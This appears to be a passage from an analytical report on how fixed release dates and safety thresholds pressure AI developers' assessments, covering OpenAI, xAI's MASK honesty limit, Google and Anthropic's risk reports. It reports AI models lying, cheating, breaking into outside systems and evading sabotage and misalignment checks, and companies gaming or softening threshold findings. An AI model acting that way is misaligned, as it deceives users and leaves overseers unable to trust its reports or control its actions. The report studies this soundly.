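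It is less clear that OpenAI had to break a public promise. The coverage suggests that the October plan became public with the news of its cancellation. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that OpenAI was planning to launch the model "sometime in October" and that it "seems" the company had been preparing to do so. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. None of these articles mentions an earlier announcement of the date. The date was most likely internal, and it seems to have been a month rather than a specific day.

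The case therefore shows that OpenAI can abandon an internal plan because of a safety result, but not whether it would have done so after promising customers a specific release date. Cancelling was also easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so customers already had new models.

Releasing the model, on the other hand, would have been unusually risky for OpenAI's reputation. The company's agents had gained access to an Australian government Medicare portal in June and broken into Hugging Face in July, and a model that exceeded its authorization would have invited comparison with both incidents. That same September, Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, so releasing a model that had just failed the company's own tests would have been awkward. These pressures don't make the decision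 less sensible, but OpenAI might decide differently without them.

One cancellation is also not enough to calculate how often this happens. Outsiders rarely learn of a release that a company postponed before announcing it, or of a model that barely passed because a launch was close.

### Ranges and conditional dates

A company could announce a range instead of a day, such as a release between October and December. A range better reflects how uncertain the date is, and the company could spend three weeks fixing a problem and still release the model when it said it would. Customers can still plan, though less precisely. However, both customers and managers inside the company may treat October as the release date.

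A range of release dates probably helps only if the company also uses it for its staffing plans, its managers' bonuses and its promises to customers. In December 2002, a slide for NASA's head gave the "most probable" date for the Node 2 launch as 19 March to 19 April 2004. The next line read "Program Target Remains 2/19/04". NASA had kept an honest estimate next to the target, as advice on software estimation recommends, but it still managed its staff towards the target.

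The same managers left the date of another shuttle flight open. In a September 2002 email, NASA listed that flight as "No Earlier Than" 13 November 2003 because it was still checking whether it could prepare the vehicle by then. It kept an exact date for Node 2, where a delay would have done the most political damage.

Letting an organisation miss some deadlines may not be enough to prevent a rush to meet them. The FDA could miss the deadline for one drug in ten and still meet its target, but approvals piled up before the deadline. In 2008 the agency began to relax its adherence to the deadlines. Carpenter's safety comparison covers drugs approved up to 2007, so it can't show whether that improved safety.

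A release date can also depend on test results. A developer could promise to release a model no earlier than 1 October, and only after eight weeks of testing on the final version without a serious fault. If training finishes six weeks late, the release moves by six weeks and the tests keep their full length. A major change to the model would restart the eight weeks. Safety staff would no longer have to argue for a delay, because the announced terms would already require it.

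A conditional date protects testing time better than it protects the judgment of the results. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a serious fault or a major change, and more depends on that decision in week seven, when a single finding could delay the release by two months. NASA had a rule that tied the next launch to resolving an anomaly, but got around it by not calling the foam an anomaly. A developer that wants a conditional date to hold would need to write down beforehand, with examples, which results stop the count.

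Nobody appears to have tested whether ranges or conditional dates lead to safer AI releases. The case for them rests mostly on calculations about testing time and on what went wrong with fixed dates elsewhere. The Board considered deadlines an important management tool, but recommended that NASA review them regularly to make sure people recognised and accepted any extra risk they were taking to meet them. An AI developer could do the same whenever its testing time shrinks, by recalculating how much assurance a clean result still provides and asking the person who set the date to sign off on the new figure.

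## What a costly threshold does to the finding of whether it is crossed

A fixed release date puts pressure on any test that takes time, while a safety threshold puts pressure mainly on results close to it. Suppose a company has promised to delay any model that scores 50 or more on a test of some dangerous ability, and a delay would cost $300 million. A model that scores 49 is hardly less dangerous than one that scores 51, but the company avoids the $300 million cost. If the model scores 20 or 85, there is little room to dispute whether it crosses the threshold.

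The best way for a company to stay under a threshold is to make the model safer, which is what the threshold should encourage. But the company can also get a lower score from much the same model, decide that the rule doesn't cover the model, or interpret the rule as requiring less. Each of these can be justified in a particular case, and the people who decide may be sincere. The problem also occurs outside AI, where pollution auditors and loan officers tend to avoid findings that would cost someone money.

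### A limit on lying

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, had one of the few safety limits that came down to a single number. In August 2025 it announced that it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The version of the framework that xAI (2025) published in December kept this limit.

MASK uses 1,000 questions to test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model about the mammoths without giving it a role. If it tells the tourist yes but answers no without the role, that counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

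xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 0.43 for Grok 4. xAI published this score in the same month as the limit, and customers had been using Grok 4 since July, so the company may have known the score when it settled on the limit. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave 0.49 for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, and 0.46 for the version that answers directly.

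With 1,000 questions, chance can move a score by a few hundredths. The standard error, the typical gap between a score and the model's true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016. Grok 4 scored more than four standard errors below the limit, so it almost certainly didn't pass by luck. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored less than one standard error below the limit, so its true rate could easily have been 0.50 or 0.51.

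Suppose a model's true rate is 0.52. It should fail, since it lies on an average of 520 of the 1,000 questions, but in about 10 percent of runs it will pass by lying on fewer than 500. If the company runs the test three times independently and reports the best score, the chance of passing rises to just over a quarter. A model that should pass can also fail by chance. With a true rate of 0.49, it would fail about 27 percent of runs, so a company that gets 0.51 has an honest reason to repeat the test.

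To make chance passes less likely, a company could require a score clearly below the limit. If it required a score below 0.47, a model with a true rate of 0.50 would pass only about 3 percent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 0.46 would fail about 27 percent of the time, so the margin also makes the threshold more expensive for the company.

The 26 percent figure holds only if each run uses new questions. Repeating the same 1,000 questions raises the chance of a pass much less, because a model tends to answer a given question in the same way. If 800 of the answers never change and the other 200 are equally likely to be right or wrong on each run, a model that averages 0.52 passes only about one run in 500.

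Changing the test conditions can have a much larger effect than chance. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a lying rate of 0.47 when the model reasons first and 0.63 when it doesn't. When xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully, the rates fell to 0.21 and 0.54. The drop from 0.47 to 0.21 is about 16 standard errors. Adding the instruction is legitimate if customers get it too, because the model they use then lies less. xAI wrote that its deployed prompt had no explicit instruction of this kind, and it used the higher rates as its main results. But elsewhere in the card, it wrote that it had adopted the instruction.

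A single score of 0.49 therefore doesn't prove manipulation. xAI reported training Grok 4.1 to be more honest, which is a legitimate way to get under a limit on dishonesty, although the model still scored worse than Grok 4. A company determined to improve the number could probably have gotten a better score.

### Company accounts just above zero

A large collection of results can reveal more than a single score can. If some companies adjust their accounts to avoid reporting losses, there should be unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Researchers call this pile-up on the favourable side of a limit "bunching".

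In a 1997 study, David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev looked for signs of earnings manipulation in the accounts of American companies. They divided each company's profit by its market value, sorted the results into narrow bands and counted the companies in each. Without manipulation, the count in a band should be close to the average of the two bands next to it. They found far fewer companies than expected just below zero and far more just above it. They estimated that 30 to 44 percent of companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to show a profit, and that 8 to 12 percent of those heading for a small fall in earnings had turned it into a rise.

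Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that the method used to find the pile-up could have created it. The method divides earnings by market value. Investors tend to value loss-making companies less, so the division moves small losses further from zero and leaves a gap just below it. The choice of which companies to include could have a similar effect. Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk replied in 2015 that these problems don't explain the pattern. Even a real pile-up needn't come from creative accounting, because a manager who sees a small loss coming can cut costs or work harder to win one more order. In 2003, Patricia Dechow, Scott Richardson and Irem Tuna looked for signs that companies with small profits had inflated them through accounting choices, but could not confirm that this explained the gap.

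Ron Kasznik's 1999 study is closer to the situation at an AI developer, because it concerned managers who had published a forecast of their own company's earnings. Kasznik examined accruals, which record income or expenses before or after the money changes hands. Managers have some discretion over them, for instance when they estimate how many customers won't pay. He found that managers who had forecast too high used this discretion to raise reported earnings towards the forecast. The main weakness is that researchers can't observe which accruals are discretionary. They have to estimate what the accruals would normally have been, so a company doing unusually well or badly can appear to be manipulating its earnings when it isn't.

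AI developers have published far too few comparable scores for a bunching test. The results tables in xAI's 2025 model cards give six different scores on the original MASK test. Three are between 0.46 and 0.49, and none are between 0.50 and 0.62. This looks a little like bunching, but six scores can easily fall that way by chance. Grok 4 Fast also scored 0.54 with the added instruction, which is in the gap but isn't reported in the tables. xAI also published two scores well over the limit, 0.63 for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning and a higher one for a coding model.

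### Exceptions for particular models

That coding model came out about a week after the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI released the model anyway. The company said the result was not a serious concern for now because the model was meant for coding and it did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. xAI also considered the model low risk because it had less knowledge than Grok 4 of dangerous subjects such as virology and hacking.

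Critics didn't accept this. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that the limit made no exception for weaker models or particular uses. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, added that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it works as an agent, as coding models do. Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project, which tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies.

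The model card supports most of the critics' account. Gallagher wrote that xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model, but xAI didn't mention the threshold in the card. The omission is hardly better for xAI, since someone who read only the card wouldn't have known that the model was over the company's own limit. Gallagher also reported Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49 percent dishonesty rate as an "honesty rate" and left out Grok 4 Fast, which had one result on each side of the limit.

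xAI's defence has some merit. A model's willingness to invent mammoths for a zoo tells us little about whether it will lie about the code it has written. xAI also ran MASK without the software that normally surrounds a coding agent, so the test did not resemble the model's main use. But the company had chosen to run the test precisely because people could also use the model for general chat. A different test in the same card, closer to agents' work, was not reassuring either. Attackers who tried to divert the model from its task succeeded 26.9 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Grok 4.

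xAI might have had a better argument in its framework. The December version allowed that, for some kinds of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that the company gives only to trusted defenders. Such a clause can lead to sensible exceptions, but it also means that a company can go over its limit without technically breaking its framework. xAI did not rely on it when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

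In February 2026, Google faced the question of whether its safety framework required new evaluations of a model update. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) had announced the framework's third version the previous September. According to Gallagher, it commits Google to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

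Gallagher asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google's further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along, in which case customers had used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to evaluations of the old one.

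The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish which model Deep Think was using. Some of the higher score could also come from extra reasoning time. Comparing the new version of Deep Think with the previous one would better show how much the update added. For the safety commitment, however, the name of the underlying model shouldn't matter much. An update that greatly improves what customers can do with a product may also improve what they can do in a dangerous field, whether the improvement comes from a new model or longer reasoning.

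If Google did run the additional tests, it may have met its commitment to evaluate the update even without publishing the results. But outsiders can't check this without seeing the tests. Google could have avoided much of the dispute by stating in advance how large an improvement requires new evaluations and whether a new reasoning mode requires them too.

### Two readings of a rule

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, led to a dispute over what the company's safety framework required. It was the first model that OpenAI classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which protect against the model itself pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. OpenAI announced at the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the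 rating. According to Gallagher, it acknowledged later in the report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own over long periods. Two of OpenAI's critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

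OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable in one respect: a model that needs a person to direct it every few minutes has little opportunity to carry out a plan of its own, however good it is at hacking. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate this kind of autonomy. So if the safeguards apply only once a model has demonstrated the ability, a model could have it without triggering them. OpenAI could instead have applied the safeguards until it could rule the ability out.

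A company may not notice a genuine ambiguity in a rule until a real case comes up, so the timing of OpenAI's explanation doesn't prove bad faith. But because of that timing, outsiders can't tell whether the company had always read the rule this way. Internal guidance that gave the same reading before the model's results came in would be good evidence that it had.

xAI had a similar problem with another of its limits, though it attracted less attention. The December framework required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. AI Lab Watch had complained earlier that xAI didn't specify whether this included questions phrased to get around the safeguards. The answer makes a large difference for Grok 4.1. Its input filter, which blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model, missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions when people asked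 them directly. When they used wording intended to trick it, it missed 20 percent. The corresponding figures for chemistry were 0 and 12 percent.

Grok 4.1 comfortably met the limit on the narrower reading. The filter alone didn't meet it on the broader reading, although the model may have refused many of the questions that got through. The broader reading seems closer to the purpose of the limit, because someone who wants to misuse a model will presumably try more than asking directly.

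### What became of xAI's limit

In 2026 xAI changed both the honesty test and the rule that used it. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.27 on "a modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. The card compares this with 0.43 for Grok 4 and describes the new model as significantly more honest. But xAI had already published 0.43 as Grok 4's score on the original test. Unless Grok 4 happened to get the same score on the modified version, the two scores come from different tests, and some of the improvement may be due to the change in the test.

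The card gives no MASK score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together. xAI said that the test's instructions would interfere with the instructions each copy needs. That seems a fair technical reason, but it meant that nobody could compare this mode with the limit.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June mentions neither MASK nor any numerical limit on dishonesty. Instead, xAI decides whether to accept risk through "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", with a safety margin of unspecified size. Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a rate of 0.67 percent on MASK-Rectified, a version of the test that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. xAI described the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model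 Card* (2026) gives 1.90 percent for the next model. That figure comes from a revision, made five days after the card's original date, that corrected the MASK result.

| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate | Against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% | Under |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | Over |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 47% | Under |
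| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 63% | Over |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 49% | Under |
| Grok 4.1, without thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 46% | Under |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% | Under, on a changed test |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | Limit no longer in the framework |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | Limit no longer in the framework |

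The new scoring addresses a real fault. A model that promotes mammoths while playing a zoo employee may be following instructions, as an actor does, and commenters on the AI Lab Watch post had already doubted that MASK measured what it should. The post argued that the test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk and that 50 percent was far too lenient. A model that avoids lying isn't necessarily honest, because it can evade the question. Grok 2, for example, lied on 63 percent of the questions and was honest on only 14 percent. Dropping the limit may therefore have reduced safety very little.

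xAI also doesn't seem to have dropped the limit to get a particular model released. Grok 4.20 had scored well below 50 percent, though on the modified test. The new framework uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI models, so regulation may have been the main reason for the rewrite.

People outside xAI still can't tell how much of the fall from 49 percent to less than 1 percent comes from greater honesty and how much from more lenient scoring, because the company's cards don't give an old model's score on the new test or a new model's score on the old one. Testing a single model on both versions would give a rough idea. Similarly, when statistical agencies change how they measure unemployment, they publish both series for a while so that people can see how much of a change comes from the new method.

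xAI published scores of 63 and 71.9 percent and released both models anyway, so it had little reason to interfere with the test. Paradoxically, this means that xAI's unflattering numbers may be easier to trust than a narrow pass from a company that takes its limits seriously.

### When companies chose the expensive side

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the more demanding safeguards required above a capability threshold without having established that the model had crossed it. Anthropic's framework sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third level, ASL-3, called for stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use to develop weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 required them.

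When the evidence on Claude Opus 4 was ambiguous, Anthropic chose the stricter safeguards as a precaution, even though it had an incentive to find the model under the threshold, which would have been cheaper. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's framework, later described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, and its decision on Claude Opus 4 supports his view.

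However, the decision was less burdensome than it might have been. Anthropic had already been preparing the safeguards and could release the model on the day it announced them. The week before, it had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against certain employees with access to the systems that handle the model. Anthropic presented this as a clarification of the rule's scope. The change may have reflected a realistic view of what any company can do against its own trusted staff, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, and may have been a way to avoid some of the threshold's burden.

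OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity is a stronger example, because OpenAI had already paused some of its work on Astra in August, when it warned that the model might be Critical. A finding in September that Astra was below the threshold might have allowed OpenAI to relax some of its stricter security measures, but it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

It also had an unusually convenient way to avoid the rating. It was already rewriting its framework, so it could have waited for a new definition of "Critical" or written one that Astra didn't meet. Such a change would have been hard to hide so soon after the August warning, but a company could probably have defended it by pointing out that nobody had tested the old definition on a real model before.

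OpenAI's reputation may have made the finding easier to accept. Withdrawing its August warning would have been embarrassing, and a reputation for exceptional hacking ability can help sell a model to people who defend computer networks. The rating didn't prevent the release, since OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and launched Astra two days later. The same is true of Claude Opus 4. Both cases show that a company will pay for safeguards when a threshold requires them. They don't show that it would report a crossing if it lacked adequate safeguards and had to give up the model.

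The rewrite tied requirements more clearly to what OpenAI is doing with a model. Each stage from research to external deployment now has its own safeguards, whereas the usual procedure in 2025 led up to a decision about release. A worrying result during research could therefore lead to tighter controls on that research months before anyone plans a launch. That should make the result easier to report, provided the company doesn't postpone difficult findings until the final stage.

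## Anthropic's 2026 move from hard thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic's thresholds also triggered burdensome requirements, and in February 2026 the company removed most of them. The same day, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published an account of how the old rules had put pressure on the company's risk assessments. By November, Anthropic had issued two risk reports and declared one of its most serious thresholds met, so readers can now compare his predictions with what followed.

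### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic used to describe its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund interpreted this as an implied promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

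Anthropic's promise at first let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Implied pause in development and deployment | No such promise |
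| AI research thresholds | A model that can do the work of an entry-level remote researcher; above that, one that dramatically accelerates progress | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards already in place | Required | Still required |
| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
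| Overall risk | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic dropped the lower of its two AI research thresholds in the same month it admitted that it had trouble ruling out that a model had crossed that threshold. The timing looks bad, but Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also reported that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results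 were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

### Karnofsky's testimony

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its version. In his experience, a public requirement did the most good when the company could meet it with effort.

Karnofsky's best example is the ASL-3 requirement to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic had to build filters into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. That took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic became better at resisting these attacks than it would have been without the policy, because everyone knew leadership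 had publicly backed the goal. Having to publish a report on the safeguards also helped, since anyone who wanted to weaken a filter knew the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

Staff generally understood the requirements for the next levels to include protecting the models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He also thought the public would gain little, because competitors would keep developing their models and the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments.

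Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be good enough. Either conclusion would have let the company avoid a pause. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wrote, "I have felt the pressure and wish we weren't in that world."

Karnofsky's remedy was a risk report that only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. He expected people to find it easier to be honest when their conclusions didn't trigger drastic consequences that the company had imposed on itself. The roadmap was meant to keep up the pressure for better safeguards by setting goals that the staff responsible for them considered achievable. He compared this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries for a personal record than for a world record. He acknowledged that the roadmap might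 be a weaker incentive, because missing a goal now leads to embarrassment and poor performance reviews rather than a halt in training.

Karnofsky's admission of pressure is credible because it doesn't make his employer look good. His judgement that the pressure did no harm is weaker evidence, since most participants in Jørgensen's anchoring experiment wrongly believed that the customer's number hadn't affected them. Karnofsky also had reasons to present the change favourably, because he led it and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

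### Would Anthropic have paused?

Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage. A pause would prevent all of the damage but cost the company $5 billion. A frank risk report would cost $50 million and prevent 5 percent of the damage by alerting customers and governments. A company that cared about the damage as much as its own money would publish the report if it thought the model was more than 10 percent likely to be dangerous, but would pause only above 50 percent.

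If the company puts the chance at 30 percent, a promise to pause leads to no action, while the report prevents $150 million of damage on average. At 60 percent, a pause prevents $6 billion on average, 20 times the report's $300 million, provided the company doesn't rewrite its policy instead. If there is only a one in twenty chance that the company would keep its promise, the promise and the report prevent the same amount of damage on average.

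Karnofsky doesn't think any leading AI company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused. They were at first rather negative about the rewrite, because the old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report that called the risk unacceptable while justifying the release would not get the same reaction.

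They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more. They still worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding risk reports, and that Anthropic would continue to set its own goals and judge its own progress.

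Commenters on Karnofsky's post were harsher. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

Some commenters also argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the policy whenever it likes. This is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's new commitments, but it also means the old promise offered less protection than its defenders thought. The promise may still have had some value, because rewriting the policy took Karnofsky a year and damaged trust in the company.

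### What the risk reports disclosed

If Karnofsky was right, Anthropic should have become more willing to report unwelcome findings after February. METR's reviews provide an outside check on this. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report Anthropic had written shortly before the new policy, on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and, on 3 March, a revised one. METR expected the public version to be changed to match the revision.

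Anthropic published its first full risk report with the new policy. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding on the risks from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR considered the survey poor evidence because of its sample size, the way it framed its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

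In its second report, in August, Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, but neither above "low", according to ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", even though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses a case of unmonitored AI agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

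These disclosures fit Karnofsky's prediction, but they are an easy test of it because "low" is still a reassuring rating, and raising a rating to that level did Anthropic little harm.

METR reviewed the report's misalignment section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was "low", but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review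 but did neither.

Removing a penalty can make assessors more willing to report a danger, but it doesn't make them better at detecting one. If Anthropic's methods missed a higher risk, its staff could honestly report "low" under either policy.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's November review is a harder test of Karnofsky's argument because it concerned a result very close to a threshold. Anthropic had changed the AI research threshold again by the August report. Under the version in force from July, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

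February's version compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. Suppose models improved by an average of 10 points a year in that period, and by 15 a year in the fastest sustained stretch. February's threshold would then be 20 points a year, and July's would be 30. But the word "expects" also lets Anthropic count an acceleration that hasn't happened yet, so the July version could be harder or easier to meet than February's.

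Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", in the public version of its August report. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

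METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

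Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate, since the estimate was 1.97. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and wouldn't have known that Anthropic's staff thought they might be over the threshold. The people who made the estimate had recorded their doubt, so the problem was what Anthropic reported publicly, not what they believed. Karnofsky's remedy didn't prevent this, even though crossing the threshold would no longer have required a pause. Anthropic may have wanted to keep competitors from learning how fast it was moving, but "roughly two" would have revealed hardly more than the statement did.

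### The November declaration

METR also spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

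An index combining many benchmarks gave a factor of about 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Even an impartial assessor couldn't tell from these figures whether the true factor was above or below 2, which supports Anthropic's complaint that its thresholds are ambiguous.

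METR had better evidence than the benchmarks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's evaluators found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for giving METR so much access and accepted the redactions in exchange, but suggested that Congress should demand the full report.

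Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, is dated 26 October. Zinner compared this version with two amendments:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards; it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
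| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models |

The day before the last amendment, Anthropic published a system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company didn't think the model met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The assessment is consistent with the declaration, which was about where Anthropic's research was heading.

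The declaration is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view. Anthropic had previously defined its highest AI research threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress. Meeting that threshold would have required security that Karnofsky considered unachievable without something like a pause. Under the new policy, the company could declare the threshold met and continue training models. It planned to keep fuller records of AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and do more research on security and alignment.

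By relying on expectations, Anthropic also avoided the question of whether it had already crossed the threshold in the summer. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thought the observed acceleration was already enough to cross it. The July policy also counted expected progress. Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high, and it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. Still, if one indicator stood at 1.97 in July and the company expected AI to help more with each new model, it's hard to see why it didn't expect to pass 2. Outsiders can't tell whether its reasons were good enough, because Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind either decision.

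### Other reasons to declare it

The simplest alternative to Karnofsky's explanation is that the evidence changed. Mowshowitz lists estimates of the speed-up from autumn 2026 that rose from at least 1.5 in one system card to about 1.7 in another, and to about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. A company with a strict policy might also have changed its mind as the numbers rose. METR had also published its findings five days before the declaration, so Anthropic would have struggled to maintain that the threshold was still some way off.

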